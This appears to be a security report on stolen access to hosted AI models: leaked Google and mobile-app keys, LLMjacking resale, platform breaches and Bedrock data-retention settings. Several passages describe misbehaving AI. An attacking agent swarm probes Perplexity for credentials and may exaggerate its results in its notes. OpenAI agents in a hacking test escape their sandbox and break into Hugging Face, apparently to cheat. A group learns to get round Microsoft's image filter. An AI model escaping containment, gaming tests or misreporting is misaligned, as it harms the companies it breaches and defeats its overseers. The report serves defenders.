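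A deleted key takes time to stop working. TechRadar's *You have no way to revoke it faster* reports that researchers at the security company Aikido could still use Google API keys for up to 23 minutes after deleting them. Google attributed this to propagation delay, the time a change takes to reach all its servers. Aikido recommended monitoring a deleted key for half an hour. The insurer would need to do that and also check its bill a day or two later.

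### Keys inside mobile apps

Mobile apps can expose keys as web pages can, because anyone can download an Android app and search its code. *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, by the mobile security company Quokka, describes a scan of 250,000 apps, 39.5% of which contained Google API keys. The scan found only about 35,000 different keys across those almost 99,000 apps, so many apps must share keys.

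Quokka didn't report how many of the keys could call Gemini. Most may still only load maps or identify a Firebase project, so the evidence doesn't fully support Quokka's title.

CloudSEK did test the keys it found in the 10,000 most-installed Android apps, and 32 keys in 22 apps could call Gemini. If the same rate, 0.22% of apps, applied to Quokka's sample, about 550 of its apps would have had such a key. The real figure could be quite different, because popular apps may have more careful developers or be more likely to use Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices* dates CloudSEK's report to 8 April, about four months after Google began blocking leaked keys. An earlier scan might therefore have found more.

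CloudSEK also queried Google's service to check whether each key's project held any files, which Truffle Security's test hadn't done. Only one project did at the time. It belonged to ELSA Speak, an English-learning app with more than 10 million installs, and the files included audio that probably came from users practising their pronunciation. The developers of all 22 apps, including Google's own app for merchants, risked a large bill.

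CloudSEK put the combined installs of the 22 apps at more than 500 million. That figure measures how widely copies of the keys had spread, but is a poor guide to how many users had data at risk. Mobile apps are also harder to fix than websites. The insurer could remove a key from its website in minutes, but the old version of its app would stay on customers' phones until they updated it. Replacing the key is the only sure fix, but it can break older versions of the app.

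Some apps contain credentials that were always meant to be secret. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) found one AI companion app whose code included its developer's OpenAI token and a Google Cloud private key.

### Customers' mistakes and providers' defaults

Under shared responsibility, customers look after their own keys and settings, so these scans mostly measure how well customers do that. They can't show whether a provider isolates its tenants from one another or protects its own machines. Google first labeled Truffle Security's report "Customer Issue", treating the exposed keys as entirely the customer's responsibility. According to CloudSEK, a Google representative also initially cited shared responsibility when telling the Mexican team that it had to pay.

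Defaults make that division less clear. Google chose to leave new keys unrestricted and to let old ones call a new service. Security companies and Google itself have had keys exposed, so carelessness alone does not explain the problem. Google also removed much of the risk by changing a rule on its own side. Scans of the same unchanged web pages before and after 19 June would have produced very different counts.

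Google has since changed another default. Firebase AI Logic lets apps call Gemini through Firebase, and App Check verifies that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reported that Firebase had turned on App Check for new projects by July and would do so for all remaining projects on 2 November. Customers could delay the change until 21 January 2027, and had good reason to, because any released version of an app without App Check would lose access to Gemini. Introducing a safe default with a new feature is much easier because customers have not yet built on it.

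Outside scans can find publicly exposed keys, but they can't detect every weak setting, such as whether a customer has turned off logging or given an agent too many permissions. Counting those settings requires access to customers' accounts. Cloud security companies have this access for their own clients, but those clients may not resemble other customers. For example, a small firm that tried a model once and forgot about it is unlikely to have bought a security product.

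The size of the companies in a survey also affects its results. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of exposing a model endpoint to the internet, independently of the others. A company with two projects has about a 10% chance of having at least one exposed endpoint, while a company with 50 has a 92% chance. A survey of large companies could therefore report that nearly all of them had exposed endpoints, even though 95% of their projects had none. The share of projects affected is a better guide to how carefully people configure them.

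Default settings can also determine a survey's results. The three cloud platforms leave invocation logs off by default, so a survey would count customers who never touched the setting together with those who deliberately kept the logs off. Similarly, a survey of agents' permissions taken before AWS narrowed AgentCore's default role would have counted everyone who had accepted that role. To separate customers' decisions from the provider's, a survey would have to record who changed each setting and when.

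## Records of stolen access and breached platforms

Unlike scans for exposed keys, incident records document keys that thieves have actually used. They come from companies that investigate break-ins, from courts and from victims. Most recent records concern LLMjacking, in which a thief uses stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen credentials to access hosted language models. According to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, the first case began with a known flaw in a web framework. The attacker used it to steal cloud credentials and had a script that could check keys for ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

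### What a stolen key is worth

Suppose a thief steals an API key from the insurer. The key can call a model that has a quota of 10 million tokens a minute and costs $8 per million tokens, averaged over prompts and answers. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any key:

- Cost per minute: 10 × $8 = $80
- Cost per day: $80 × 1,440 minutes = $115,200

The thief pays none of this and can sell the access. Techzine reports that one campaign resold access at 40–60% below retail price. At those discounts, customers would pay the thief between $46,080 and $69,120 for the insurer's tokens.

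Real thefts can cost far more than in the example. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The hourly cost was about 26 times that in the example, and each call cost just under $2. At $8 per million tokens, $2 would pay for 250,000 tokens, which a coding agent could use in one call if it sends its whole history with every step. The thief may also have chosen a more expensive model.

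In the example, only the quota limits the loss, and thieves have found ways around quotas. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid rate limits. A limit can also take effect too late to prevent a large bill. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, which covers research by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that in May 2026 a thief with a long-term key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed the traffic.

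Some attackers run up a victim's bill to hurt the victim rather than to use the model. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting."

### From theft to use

A theft usually passes through several stages, and different controls apply to each:

| Stage | What the thief does | What could stop it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Finds a key in public code, breaks into a system that stores one, or tricks someone into giving up a token | Short-lived credentials; removing secrets from code and its history | Code scans; a provider's warning about a leaked key |
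| Testing | Makes a few small calls to check that the key works | Limits on which networks can use the key | Audit events showing a new address or program |
| Preparation | Turns on models, creates more keys, looks up quotas | Least privilege; an organisation-wide policy | Records of administrative changes |
| Resale | Adds the key to a service that sells access | Revoking the key; suspending or seizing the service | One key in use from many addresses |
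| Use | Lets paying customers run models | Quotas and spending caps | Usage alerts, invocation logs and abuse monitoring |

The insurer has the best chance of preventing a large bill at the testing stage, but a budget alert won't help then because the test calls cost almost nothing. Help Net Security described one group that kept its test requests small enough not to set off victims' alerts. The insurer would need an alert for any call, however small, from an unfamiliar address.

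An experiment in 2024 showed how much time can pass between testing and heavy use. The security company Permiso had investigated several AWS customers whose stolen credentials had been used on Bedrock. None had turned on invocation logs, so they couldn't see what the thieves had asked. Permiso turned on logging in its own account and deliberately leaked the key on the code-sharing site GitHub. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that someone picked up the key within minutes. The logs later recorded more than 75,000 successful calls in two days, almost all for sexual role-play, including some involving child abuse.

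That burst came about 40 days after the leak, according to SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. AWS had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day and a few weeks later attached a policy meant to restrict compromised keys. By SC Media's dates, the heavy use began shortly afterward, so the policy doesn't seem to have blocked the model calls. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good practice. That is true, but a real customer who missed the first warning would have been in the same position.

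Alerts also need to reach the right people. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google advises security teams to review billing data along with finance teams. That data may still arrive late, as it did for some victims whose Gemini keys were stolen.

### Google and Mandiant's cases

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident response business Mandiant, draws on thefts that Mandiant investigated during the year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Some incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some reached a total of $1 million before they cut off access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

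Google found that thieves had begun to specialise. Some break into companies, while others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. The theft of nearly $1 million supplied a mixer called Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100–250 for similar legitimate plans.

At a hypothetical price of $8 per million tokens, $60 would buy 7.5 million tokens, or 250,000 a day for a month. A reseller who paid for tokens would lose money on any subscriber who used more. Google concluded from the price gap that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since a reseller can also cut costs by secretly substituting a cheaper model, but Google had also traced stolen keys to the service. Jet Night also announced several outages that Google thinks happened when victims revoked keys.

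Mandiant's cases also show that a company can be at risk without using AI. In several of them, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on with a stolen key. A budget based on past AI spending wouldn't have prepared such a company for the bill. An organisation-wide policy that blocks unused services would have helped, if the intruder couldn't use the stolen key to change it.

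Other intruders got in or gained more access through older kinds of weakness:

- A group that Google calls UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to reach an AI API. It also ran a fake sign-up page that tricked people into pasting in active access tokens, which let it avoid passwords and second-factor checks.
- One intruder exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that sends requests to different models, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.
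- Another created a backdoor account that looked like an internal tool for reducing bills.
- In one break-in, the intruder also searched the company's databases for passwords and sensitive columns, so a suspicious AI bill can be a sign of wider data theft.

The Google findings are good evidence of how these thefts work, but not of how much a typical one costs. The highest bills attract attention, and companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss. The figures also show what victims were charged at the time of the theft, but some may have paid less after negotiating with their provider.

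Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) quotes Google adviser Jamie Collier as saying that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but now saw a real ecosystem. Some of that growth may come from investigators knowing what to look for.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a similar resale business. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as 19 December 2024. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) details its allegations.

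In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to produce forbidden images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them.

According to the complaint, the group gave users a simple program where they could type a description of an image. The program sent the request to a proxy, a server that passed it on to Microsoft's service with a key stolen from a paying customer, so the service treated the request as that customer's. The proxy saved the finished image on a rented server and returned it to the user. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped the group learn how to get around the filter. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of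 harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and alleges that fraud using them would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. Microsoft had advised customers to switch to Entra ID, a safer method, for live applications, and those whose keys were stolen may have ignored that advice. But key-based authentication was the default for most Azure services, according to the complaint.

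The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then began blaming one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Microsoft was preparing to refer the matter to police in several countries.

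In its amended complaint, Microsoft asked for damages and a permanent injunction. For one claim, under US copyright law, it sought between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million. A preliminary injunction doesn't decide whether Microsoft's allegations are true. The seizure disrupted one group, but Google's cases show that the resale trade was thriving in 2026. Defendants who live abroad may also be hard to bring to trial or collect damages from.

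### The breaches of October 2026

Stealing keys one at a time is slow. A developer platform, which runs or helps to build software for many companies, may hold thousands of its customers' keys. In October 2026, at least nine such platforms disclosed security incidents. The table follows Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, an article for Wiz that collected the companies' statements:

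| Platform | Disclosed | Cause given by the company | Other statements by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Access to credentials | Signs of a swarm of AI agents |
| Andromeda | 9 October | – | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Access to credentials | Closing down because of the incident |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials | – |
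| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" | Agent swarm; attempted distillation |
| Railway | 20 October | Excess privileges gained in its build systems | – |
| Warp | 23 October | Software from an outside vendor | Agent swarm |
| CommandCode | 28 October | – | Attempted distillation |
| Northflank | 30 October | – | – |

By 3 November, Wiz had added Trigger.dev, Chainstack and NVIDIA's Brev. Most investigations were still under way, so the causes in the table could change.

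The companies confirmed the incidents, and Read and McCarthy report that the public accounts all describe attackers searching for environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include API keys. The attackers were especially interested in keys that gave access to AI models.

Claims about who carried out the attacks, and why, are inferences. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared piece of software that linked the attacks. One group could have been responsible, or several groups could have noticed that the same kind of company held valuable keys. OpenCode and CommandCode attributed their incidents to distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, but thieves could also have stolen the keys to resell access.

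The harm to individual users is also uncertain. Read and McCarthy describe the reports on social media as anecdotal. These reports include AI bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars and an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency through keys stored on Railway.

The evidence is stronger for two companies whose accounts Wiz could examine. Wiz attributed the theft of their keys to one of the platform breaches because that platform had previously used the keys heavily. The first unauthorised call on each key also came within 30 minutes of the reported theft, during a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations.

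Wiz published a detailed timeline for one of them:

1. The thief's first call asked for Claude Fable 5.1 and failed, so the thief's program tried Claude Opus 5.5, which worked.
2. For several days, the key received between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it was still valid.
3. On the fourth day, the thief called one model after another from dozens of addresses. All of them worked except Fable.
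4. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's quotas. Heavy traffic started 22 seconds after that.
5. Over the next 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 Bedrock calls, of which about 90% succeeded. The traffic stopped when someone dealt with the compromised key.

The customer could have noticed the theft during the first three steps. Calls using its key normally came from one vendor's machines, so a call from a home internet connection should have stood out.

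The customer had also allowed the key to use global routing, which spread the thief's calls across so many regions that AWS's limits slowed only about 6% of them. If the application needed only one region and one model, a narrower policy would have cut the loss without affecting the customer's own work.

Read and McCarthy don't explain why Fable was unavailable. Customers have had to accept extra data retention terms to use it on Bedrock, so this company may never have accepted them. Such requirements don't always stop a thief. In CrowdStrike's case, the models were blocked at first, but the intruder gained more permissions and completed the requirements through the provider's website.

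If the insurer gave a platform a long-lived key, the insurer would have to trust the platform's security as well as its own. With workload identity federation, an intruder inside the platform could still request tokens, but couldn't keep that access for days after being removed.

### The agent that targeted Perplexity

Attackers also target companies with valuable Bedrock access. On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an AI agent had tried for about two weeks in late October and early November to steal the company's Bedrock credentials.

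Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) summarizes Perplexity's statement. The attacker began with a few throwaway accounts and a few requests, then moved to rapid sweeps on 2 November. The largest sweep sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The agent tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching credentials from the cloud's metadata service, the kind of weakness Zenity had found in AgentCore. It also guessed the names of more than 3,300 files in cloud storage, and AWS's audit logs recorded the failed attempts.

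Perplexity reported that checks on outgoing web addresses and on users' permissions blocked every attempt. Its own agent product detected the activity in application logs and alerted the security team. The attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 internet addresses to avoid blocks, so limiting each account wouldn't have been enough, and Perplexity had to recognise the accounts and addresses as parts of one campaign.

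The company also found a server the attacker had left open to the public. Its files showed that a person had set the goal and that software divided the work among agents. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and later tasks returned to 19 of them for new ideas. A human attacker might have moved on after so many failures, but an agent can keep trying with little effort.

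The files also revealed intrusions at two companies that Perplexity didn't name. At one, the agent found a customer's token in the history of some code, which the developers had deleted from the current version but never cancelled. The agent used the token to take over the customer's workspace and obtain temporary AWS credentials, but these didn't give it the Bedrock access it wanted. At the other, an exposed management tool in a demonstration system let the agent collect passwords and cloud credentials for 15 hours, but it didn't get Bedrock access there either. Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the attacks were still going on, according to NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026).

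Perplexity has an interest in showing that its defences and its agent product worked, and outsiders can't easily check its account of its own systems. It acknowledged that the server was probably only part of a larger operation and that the agents may have exaggerated their achievements in their notes.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test rather than to steal model access. Akamai, an internet security company, reports that the intrusion lasted two and a half days and involved 17,600 recorded actions, with nobody directing it.

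### Thefts that nobody reports

Incident records show that people suffered harm, and the detailed ones show which control failed. At the first unnamed company, for example, someone had left an old token active, but a limit on permissions still protected Bedrock. Long-lived keys and excessive permissions recur throughout these cases. Security teams had warned about both long before companies began renting language models, and stolen model access has made these mistakes more expensive.

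The records can't show how often such thefts happen. The two intrusions that Perplexity found are public only because an attacker left a server open, and Wiz could trace its two cases because it had access to the customers' accounts. A company without that kind of help may never learn why its bill went up.

Thieves can also keep each loss small. If a reseller took the example's $115,200 of tokens a day from 2,000 keys instead of one, each victim would lose $57.60 a day. A busy company might mistake that for growth in its own usage, and the loss would be too small to justify hiring Mandiant to investigate.

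Even a victim that notices the theft may have no duty to report it. According to ITWeb, South African law requires a company to report a breach when it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone accessed personal information without permission. A thief who only ran models on the insurer's account might not have read any policyholder's data. Without an invocation log or an audit trail of stored files, the insurer could find it hard to tell whether the thief had.

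## Release records: when controls arrived

A victim may have no log of what a thief did because the provider had not yet added logging. Release notes, dated guides and launch posts show which security controls customers could have used on a given day. Providers write these records themselves, but they have little reason to exaggerate how long their customers waited, so the dates are mostly reliable. It is harder to establish why a control was delayed.

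### Claude Fable 5 reaches Bedrock

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and AWS offered it on Bedrock the same day. It was the first model on Bedrock that required customers to share their prompts and answers with the developer. Customers gave permission through a new data retention setting, which AWS released with the model.

AWS described the setting in its launch post. Customers had to change it with a command because it had no page in the console, the website where they manage their accounts. The post's text gave the wrong name for the value they had to choose, although the sample command had the right one. That command used an API key and worked only for bedrock-mantle. Later that day, AWS corrected the name and added a command for bedrock-runtime. It did not add instructions for signed requests until 10 June, so a company that had banned Bedrock API keys had no example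 to follow on launch day. However, AWS (2026) had already added the setting to its software kit for the Go programming language.

AWS's announcements were also inconsistent about where the data would go. In a short notice, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". In the launch post, it warned that the data of anyone who opted in would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". An administrator who read only the notice would have wrongly concluded that this data stayed within AWS.

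Customers had the model for three days. InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw it on 12 June, citing a US export control directive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model came back the next day. Customers' retention settings hadn't changed while it was withdrawn. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a successful call on 1 July from an account whose owner had opted in before the withdrawal. If the insurer had opted in for an experiment in June and forgotten about it, staff could have started sending text to Anthropic again in July without anyone making a new decision.

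### Who could read the prompts

AWS changed its rules on who could read customers' prompts twice between April and September 2026:

| | April 2026, all models | June 2026, Fable 5 | Autumn 2026, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for abuse checks | None | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers |
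| People who could read the text | Nobody | Anthropic's reviewers | AWS staff, if a classifier flagged it |
| What the developer received | Results from AWS's classifiers | Prompts and answers | No prompts or answers |

In April, AWS described its abuse checks as "fully automated" and made the same promise for every model on Bedrock. By autumn, it had replaced that promise with a list of rules for particular models. A company that approved Bedrock based on the April page now has to check the list each time it adopts a model.

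AWS introduced the in-house review with Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). In a blog post on 7 September, AWS (2026) named the new mode `aws_review` and described the old one, `provider_data_share`, as legacy.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares versions of companies' terms, found that on 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 launched, AWS added a right to store Bedrock inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. A lawyer who noticed the change could have expected some storage. But the terms contain about 1,000 sentences, and none of that day's changes mentioned sending prompts to a developer.

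AWS had revised the terms again by 2 September. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the clause on transfers to Anthropic still required customers to opt in but no longer referred to AWS's data processing addendum. ConductAtlas reads this as moving the authorisation for transfers from the contract to AWS's documentation. If that reading is right, the insurer's lawyers have to follow that documentation as well as the contract.

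### How the retention modes combine

AWS defines four modes, from the strictest to the most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no prompts or answers, and rejects requests to save a conversation |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own rule, which may include storage for abuse checks |
| `aws_review` | AWS may store text, and its staff may review it, if the model requires this |
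| `provider_data_share` | The same as `aws_review` today; in June it let AWS send text to the developer |

Customers can set a mode for a project and for a whole account, and each model has a default. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that nobody has chosen a mode at that level. Bedrock checks the project first, then the account, then the model, and uses the first value that isn't `inherit`. It then compares that mode with the minimum the model requires.

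Suppose the insurer has set its account to `none` and left its claims project on `inherit`. A developer in that project asks for Fable 5 through bedrock-mantle:

1. Bedrock checks the project, finds `inherit`, and moves on.
2. It checks the account and finds `none`, so that becomes the effective mode. The model's default no longer matters.
3. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`. Because `none` is stricter, the developer can't use the model.

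If the developer looks the model up, Bedrock returns something like this, adapted from AWS's example:

```json
{
  "id": "anthropic.claude-fable-5",
  "status": "unavailable",
  "data_retention": {
    "mode": "none",
    "source": "account",
    "allowed_modes": ["aws_review", "provider_data_share"]
  }
}
```

`mode` is the effective mode, `source` identifies the level that set it, and `allowed_modes` lists the modes in which the model will run. Here the developer can see that the account's setting is responsible and that an administrator would have to make a change.

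The administrator could set the claims project to `aws_review`. Bedrock would then use the project's setting and check no further, so Fable 5 would run there while the insurer's other projects stayed on `none`. Claude Opus 4.8 would also run in the claims project, but AWS wouldn't keep its prompts for review, because that model doesn't require it. The mode sets the most a customer will allow, and each model's requirements determine how much of that permission AWS uses.

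An account's setting is therefore only the default for its projects. Anyone with permission to edit a project can choose a looser mode for it, unless an organisation-wide policy forbids this.

Bedrock-runtime doesn't support separate projects, so the insurer would have to change the mode for the whole account. It could limit the change by opening a separate account for Fable 5. Bedrock-mantle allows a narrower opt-in but has no invocation log, so an insurer that wants both a narrow opt-in and a log has to set up and manage the separate account.

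The settings are also separate for each region and endpoint. On 5 July, in Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026), a tester found that an account had opted in on bedrock-runtime in June but was still on `inherit` on bedrock-mantle. Four days earlier, Classmethod had seen a call from Tokyo fail because the mode there was `default`. The tester couldn't identify why the mode was `default`, but a setting made only in another region would explain it.

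AWS's June guide used Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose text AWS retained, but also promised that nothing had changed for models older than Fable 5. The current guide uses Opus 4.8 as an example of one with no retention. The June example may have been wrong, but customers choosing a model that month couldn't tell which statement to believe.

### Enforcing a mode across a company

AWS's sample policy for zero retention denies four actions when the requested mode is anything other than `none`. Three are bedrock-mantle actions: changing the account's mode, creating a project and updating a project. The fourth changes the account's mode on bedrock-runtime. It has a different prefix, so a policy that covers only bedrock-mantle does not block it. A second sample policy lets AWS store text for abuse checks but blocks both modes that permit human review.

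These policies stop people from changing a mode but don't set one. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, warns that new accounts start on `inherit`. An administrator has to choose `none` in each account before or just after attaching the policy. If the insurer had 10 accounts and used both Bedrock endpoints in 3 regions, it would have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 settings to change.

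The article includes scripts for this work and estimates that checking 75 accounts twice a day would cost $4.50 a month. The simplest script covers one region at a time and sets only the bedrock-runtime side. The checking tool covers both endpoints but treats `inherit` on bedrock-mantle as compliant, even though that setting leaves the choice to each model. Some of OpenAI's models on Bedrock keep flagged text by default, so AWS could still store some prompts from an account that passes the check.

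### The argument over the launch

In his critique of the launch for Securosis, Chris Farris complained mainly that AWS gave customers no time to prepare. He argued that AWS could have released the retention setting and its controls before Fable 5, and that AWS had put publicity first.

The record mostly supports him on timing. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, which has a feed for customers who want to hear about changes, has no entry for the retention setting in June. It has none for Fable 5 either, so the list may just be poorly kept. A sample response in the June guide has a timestamp of 7 June, two days before the launch. This is weak evidence that the setting worked before customers heard of it, because another sample in the guide has a placeholder date from 2024. AWS may have had to keep Anthropic's new model secret, but it could have announced a retention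 setting without naming the model.

Farris also objected to the order in which AWS published its instructions. The launch post included instructions for turning on sharing. AWS published the policy for blocking it later, in an unannounced part of the guide. Farris quoted the policy in the same week, so the delay was short, but a developer could have opted in during those days. Months later, the guide still directs customers to the API rather than a console page, which makes the setting easy to miss in a routine review.

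Changing a whole account's setting requires a specific permission, so Securosis's warning that any holder of a suitable key could do it is too broad. But many companies use an asterisk in their policies to allow every Bedrock action, which automatically includes actions that AWS adds later. Developers with that access could change model settings on 8 June, and a day later they could also agree to share the company's data. Google's old map keys had gained access to Gemini in much the same way.

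An auditor could have trouble finding the change. Events from bedrock-mantle carry a different source name, and AWS doesn't list the account-wide change among the events it logs for that endpoint. CloudTrail may record it anyway, and Farris advised customers to test this in their own accounts. AWS does list an event for project updates, but the documented fields cover names and labels, not the retention mode. An auditor might learn that someone edited the claims project without learning that the edit permitted human review.

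AWS has good answers to some of this. Nobody could share data with Anthropic by accident, because the model didn't run until someone opted in, and customers who did nothing kept their existing terms. Farris acknowledged that the requirement came from Anthropic. AWS then brought the review in-house within three months, which removed the most serious objection, and existing customers didn't have to change their settings. AWS promises in its guide that customers fully control when and with whom they share data, and the blocked calls Classmethod recorded are consistent with that.

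The opt-in protected companies from accidental sharing, but much less from an employee who tried the new model without asking anyone. In its September post, AWS wrote that "security should evolve ahead of AI adoption, not behind it". In June, AWS gave customers a safe default on time, but the means to enforce it across a company arrived a few days late.

### Consent on Google's platform and Microsoft's

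Google also requires permission before a customer can use Fable, but asks for it differently. Customers accept its Advanced AI Safety Addendum in the Google Cloud console, once per project. The person accepting needs a particular permission, which Google includes in the platform's administrator role, and must confirm that they are acting for their organisation and have the authority to bind it. For Fable 5, the customer must separately enable data sharing with Anthropic.

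An AWS customer gives permission by running a command, which AWS treats as the customer's instruction without asking whether the person running it has authority. An engineer could answer Google's question carelessly, but can see from it that the decision is a legal one. At the insurer, this might lead someone to send the request to the lawyers.

Google's consent covers its "Advanced AI" category, which includes every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of OpenAI models. An administrator who accepts the addendum to try Fable also accepts it for those other models in the same project, though each still has to be enabled. Companies that want to prevent this can restrict the consent permission or disable the models. Because the permission comes with the administrator role, the insurer might have to create a narrower role for technical staff who shouldn't sign contracts.

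Asianet Newsable reported that Microsoft offered Fable 5 in Foundry on the same day as AWS did. Because Anthropic runs the model there, anyone a customer allows to deploy it can decide to send the customer's text to Anthropic. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the 30-day retention rule led Microsoft to restrict use of the models inside the company. Microsoft was selling a model under terms it found hard to accept for some of its own work, and a customer with similar data could reasonably have restricted use too.

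### What preview contracts leave out

AWS released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only as a limited preview. Preview contracts usually exclude the service-level agreement, so a customer has no claim if the feature is slow or unavailable. They also usually let the provider change or withdraw the feature without the notice it would give for a finished product.

Microsoft warns that its previews have weaker data protections. For a company with sensitive data, weaker protections can matter more than the lack of a service guarantee. The insurer could breach its contracts by testing a preview on real claim letters, even if nothing leaked. It could avoid this by testing on invented letters.

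A provider can also finish building its controls during a preview. AWS Agent Registry, a catalogue of a company's agents and tools, already had approval workflows and CloudTrail records in preview, and AWS added more features for large companies at general availability. A customer that waited for general availability got the controls and the feature together. The same control may therefore look months late when measured from the preview but on time when measured from general availability.

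General availability doesn't guarantee permanence either. Fable 5 was generally available when it disappeared from Bedrock on 12 June.

### Six launches compared

The Fable launch was one of several in which some controls came with a feature and others came later. In this table, each gap runs from the launch, except in the last row:

| Launch | Controls from the start | Controls that came later | Gap |
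|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, 28 September 2023 | IAM policies that customers wrote themselves | AWS's ready-made policies, 12 December 2023 | 75 days |
| | | Guardrails, 23 April 2024 | 208 days |
| Bedrock API keys, 7 July 2025 | New ready-made policies | Policy conditions that distinguish types of key, 4 September 2025 | 59 days |
| AgentCore, 2025 (Code Interpreter in August) | A separate virtual machine for each session | Newer metadata service only, by February 2026 | About 6 months |
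| | | Narrower default role, June–September 2026 | 10–13 months |
| bedrock-mantle, 4 December 2025 | Ready-made policies | Private network access, 12 February 2026 | 70 days |
| | | Projects with separate access control, 26 February 2026 | 84 days |
| | | Usage metrics, 1 June 2026 | 179 days |
| | | Invocation log | Still missing |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, 9 June 2026 | Model blocked until the customer opts in | Published policy for blocking the opt-in | Days |
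| | | Review by AWS instead of Anthropic, 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| Gemini access through old Google keys, reported 21 November 2025 | Optional restrictions on each key | Rejection of unrestricted keys, 19 June 2026 | 210 days from the report |

AWS tended to release Bedrock controls for individual users first and add a way to make them compulsory later. It released the Guardrails filters in April 2024, and 329 days later it added a policy condition that let administrators require them on model calls. Central enforcement across a whole organisation became generally available in April 2026.

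The bedrock-mantle endpoint is an example of how long customers can wait for basic monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025) presented the new endpoints as easy to adopt because existing applications needed only a new web address. But after the change, several controls no longer covered an application's traffic. AWS extended private network access to the endpoint in February (AWS, 2026) and added projects two weeks later.

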